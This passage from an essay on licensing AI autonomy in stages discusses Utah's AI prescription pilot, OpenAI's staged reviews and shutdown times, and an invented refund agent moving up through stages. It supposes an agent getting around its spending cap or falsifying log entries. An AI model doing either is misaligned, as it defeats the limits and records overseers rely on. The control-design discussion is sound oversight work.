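Caban proposes that the graders of any test that decides whether an AI system goes into use should reach at least 0.80 on a score of this kind, Krippendorff's alpha. That threshold is for agreement between graders, not between a grader and the AI. But the State of Utah's slides report that the clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If so, their agreement with each other is probably also around 0.6. This suggests that one doctor's opinion is too inconsistent a standard for detecting a small rate of serious errors, not that the AI is unsafe.

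The severity of the disagreements is more informative than their number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report from about three months in, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes the disputed cases as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Nobody had reported a serious incident, but outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses.

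The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently. That is right, because a doctor who approves each renewal is part of the system that produced the record. The Utah Medical Board (2026) went further, arguing that every refill requires a clinical reassessment. This is a weaker objection to the AI in particular, since Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. A fair test would compare the AI with how doctors actually handle renewals, and Utah hasn't published one.

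Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This is reasonable if doctors think the AI refers too many cases, but the 91% figure applies to the more cautious version. The extra renewals would come from cases the AI previously treated as doubtful. Doctors should review a new batch of those cases before the company counts the earlier results towards phase two.

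For phase two, the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If each patient has one case, finding no errors in a sample of 100 would rule out only error rates above 3%, compared with 0.3% for finding none in all 1,000.

Utah has since made some improvements. It started an independent evaluation, had the company clarify who is liable, removed a drug from the list and formed a joint working group with the medical board. It also has a second agreement, with a company called Legion, that covers psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce says that the AI must hand over to a clinician at once if it detects suicidality, mania or pregnancy. The first 250 requests again get closer review. Using the same number for such different medicines suggests that the state didn't base it on the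 harm an error could do. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of review by doctors.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

AI companies have begun to set up stages of their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages, which are research, use by its staff, and release, with a review before a model moves from one to the next. During research, the model works in closed environments without live internet access. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring automatically stops a job if the model reaches the internet, and the company can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

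A licence could directly adopt a stopping time, since it limits the damage from a fault that affects every copy of an agent at once. A fleet of agents that takes 35 seconds to stop would issue about 12 more refunds at a rate of 20 a minute, or 700 at 20 a second.

Having employees use a model before release gives OpenAI a real-world record, but employees aren't typical users. They know the product and have less reason to abuse it, so good results with them are better evidence that the model avoids mistakes in ordinary work than that it handles fraud well.

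OpenAI wants safety cases to support such decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. These reviews are a company's own procedure, and a licence would add an outside authority with the power to refuse.

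### Users who extend autonomy on their own

Most AI agents gain autonomy with only the user's permission. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without individual approval of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

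These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be a sensible way to supervise. But they are giving the agent more autonomy based on their impression of its past work, usually without counting its errors. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using it, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. Relying on impressions matters little when a programmer can undo the agent's changes. For an agent that moves other people's money, a licence should prevent an employee from removing the approval step by changing a setting.

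### An illustration: an agent that issues refunds

This scheme is an invented example for an online shop, and a real one would need different numbers. A serious error means paying someone who isn't entitled to a refund, paying the wrong account, or refusing a customer who is clearly entitled. The sample has to include refusals, because otherwise an agent that refused everyone would show no errors.

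| Stage | What simulation can establish | Real evidence needed to move up | Error rate this rules out | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | The agent can use its tools and follows the policy in the scenarios tested | 60 conversations with people who play customers | Above 5% | Not applicable |
| 2. Recommendations without effect | Which kinds of request need the closest checking | 300 live requests | Above 1% | 6 serious errors in 300 requests |
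| 3. Action with approval | How the agent reacts to rare tricks and failed payments | 1,000 live requests | Above 0.3% | 10 serious errors in 1,000 requests |
| 4. Capped action | Whether the cap and the emergency stop work | 3,000 audited requests | Above 0.1% | 3 serious errors in 3,000 audited requests |
| 5. Wider action | Whether an update makes known cases worse | 3,000 audited requests every three months, to stay at this stage | Above 0.1% | 3 serious errors in 3,000 audited requests |

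The case numbers come from the rule of three and assume that reviewers find no serious errors in a random sample.

In simulation, the agent deals with simulated customers and a copy of the shop's database. The shop can run 100,000 conversations and fix whatever goes wrong, but it shouldn't treat the result as an error rate, because real customers behave so differently. The 60 conversations with people check for gross failures, with little effort, before the agent handles real requests.

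When the agent makes **recommendations without effect**, it reads live requests and records what it would do, while employees decide as usual. Employees shouldn't see the agent's answer before they decide, or they may go along with it. The requests are real, but the agent doesn't talk to the customers, so this stage can't show whether it asks the right questions.

The agent starts talking to them at the **action with approval** stage, where an employee has to accept each decision before it takes effect. The log must keep both the agent's original proposal and the final outcome.

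With **capped action**, the agent can issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, and all copies together can issue at most 200 a day, so the worst possible loss is $10,000 a day. Employees audit the cases afterwards. If each audit takes three minutes, 3,000 audits take 150 hours. **Wider action** raises the limits to, say, $500 per refund and 2,000 refunds a day, but larger refunds still need approval.

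Requiring zero errors would fail many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the 0.1% limit, would get through 3,000 cases without an error only about 55% of the time. The shop could instead plan for 6,300 cases and allow two errors. This test rules out the same error rate, and the good agent would pass it 87% of the time. The shop has to choose between the two tests in advance, because extending the test whenever an error turns up would give a bad agent extra chances to pass.

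The demotion rule for capped action involves a similar trade-off. In a block of 3,000 audited cases, an agent with a true error rate of 0.02% has about a 2% chance of making three or more serious errors and being demoted by bad luck. If its true rate rises to 0.2%, the chance of demotion is about 94%.

Some events should lead to demotion regardless of the agent's error rate. If the agent tries to get around its cap or falsifies a log entry, it should lose its autonomy at once, because a low error rate isn't reassuring if the agent hides its errors. Two identical errors with the same cause should also stop every copy of the agent until someone has found out why they happened. After a wave of fraud or a new refund policy, the agent should need approval again for the affected requests, even if it has done nothing wrong.

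### Is this too slow for systems that change every few months?

At a busy shop, an agent would generally reach the last stage before its model was out of date, though an industry critic could argue otherwise. With 500 refund requests a day, the agent would receive 300 within a day and 1,000 within two, and the capped stage would take about 15 days at 200 cases a day. The shop would probably wait longer for the record to include weekends, a sale and the end of a month than for enough cases.

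The objection is much stronger for a small shop. With 20 requests a day, the same stages would take 15, 50 and 150 days, or about seven months. Progress can be this slow in practice, as in Utah's pilot, which was still in its first phase in July, six months after launch. A small shop could pool its record with those of other shops that use the same agent and a similar policy, accept a higher error rate because its losses are small, or stay at the approval stage. It shouldn't use simulated cases to replace the missing real ones.

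An updated agent also needn't repeat every stage. While the old version keeps working, the new one can replay past requests and make recommendations on 300 live ones. If it does no worse than the old version, it can take over at the capped stage, where its mistakes do little harm. In the busy shop, this would take a few weeks of reviewing and wouldn't interrupt service to customers. An urgent security fix could go live without this trial, under a lower cap.

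This shortcut works best for small updates. A much more capable model may get the same refunds right and still behave differently in situations that the old requests don't include, for example by getting around the cap in a way its predecessor never did. It should repeat the approval stage even if it does better on every replayed case. If the new model is safer, the delay for refunds means a few more weeks of the old version's mistakes. For a medical AI that might prevent deaths, the regulator would have to give the harm from delay much more weight.

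### Do supervised records make an agent look too safe?

A log that contains only final outcomes makes a supervised agent look more reliable than it is, because it leaves out the errors that employees caught. If 2% of the agent's proposals are serious errors and employees catch 80% of them, the logged error rate is 0.4%. If the same agent worked without those employees, the rate would rise to 2%.

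Keeping the original proposals solves only part of this problem, because the log doesn't mark the errors that employees missed. To estimate how many they miss, the shop can mix 100 deliberately wrong proposals into the queue, making sure that none of them can be paid. If employees catch 80, then the 1.6% of real proposals that they rejected as serious errors make up about 80% of the agent's serious errors, and its true rate is about 1.6% / 0.8 = 2%. Allowing for chance in the 100 planted cases, the rate could be anywhere from about 1.8% to 2.3%.

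The same exercise tests the employees. If they catch only 30 of the 100, they are approving refunds without reading them, and the approval stage provides no protection and little evidence. Utah could run this test in phase one by adding invented patients who have a hidden reason to stop a drug.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, especially if whoever writes them thinks of the same mistakes employees already look for. The estimate of 2% could then be too low, so someone should also investigate a small random sample of approved refunds by checking the payment records or calling the customer.

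Neither method can measure how customers will react once nobody is checking. When people learn that an agent pays claims under $50 by itself, some will make false claims for $49. The approval stage won't contain much of this fraud, because the opportunity doesn't exist yet. The shop can use simulation to test the agent against known kinds of fraud, but it will learn how much fraud there is only after it removes the approval step. The first cap should therefore be an amount the shop can afford to lose.
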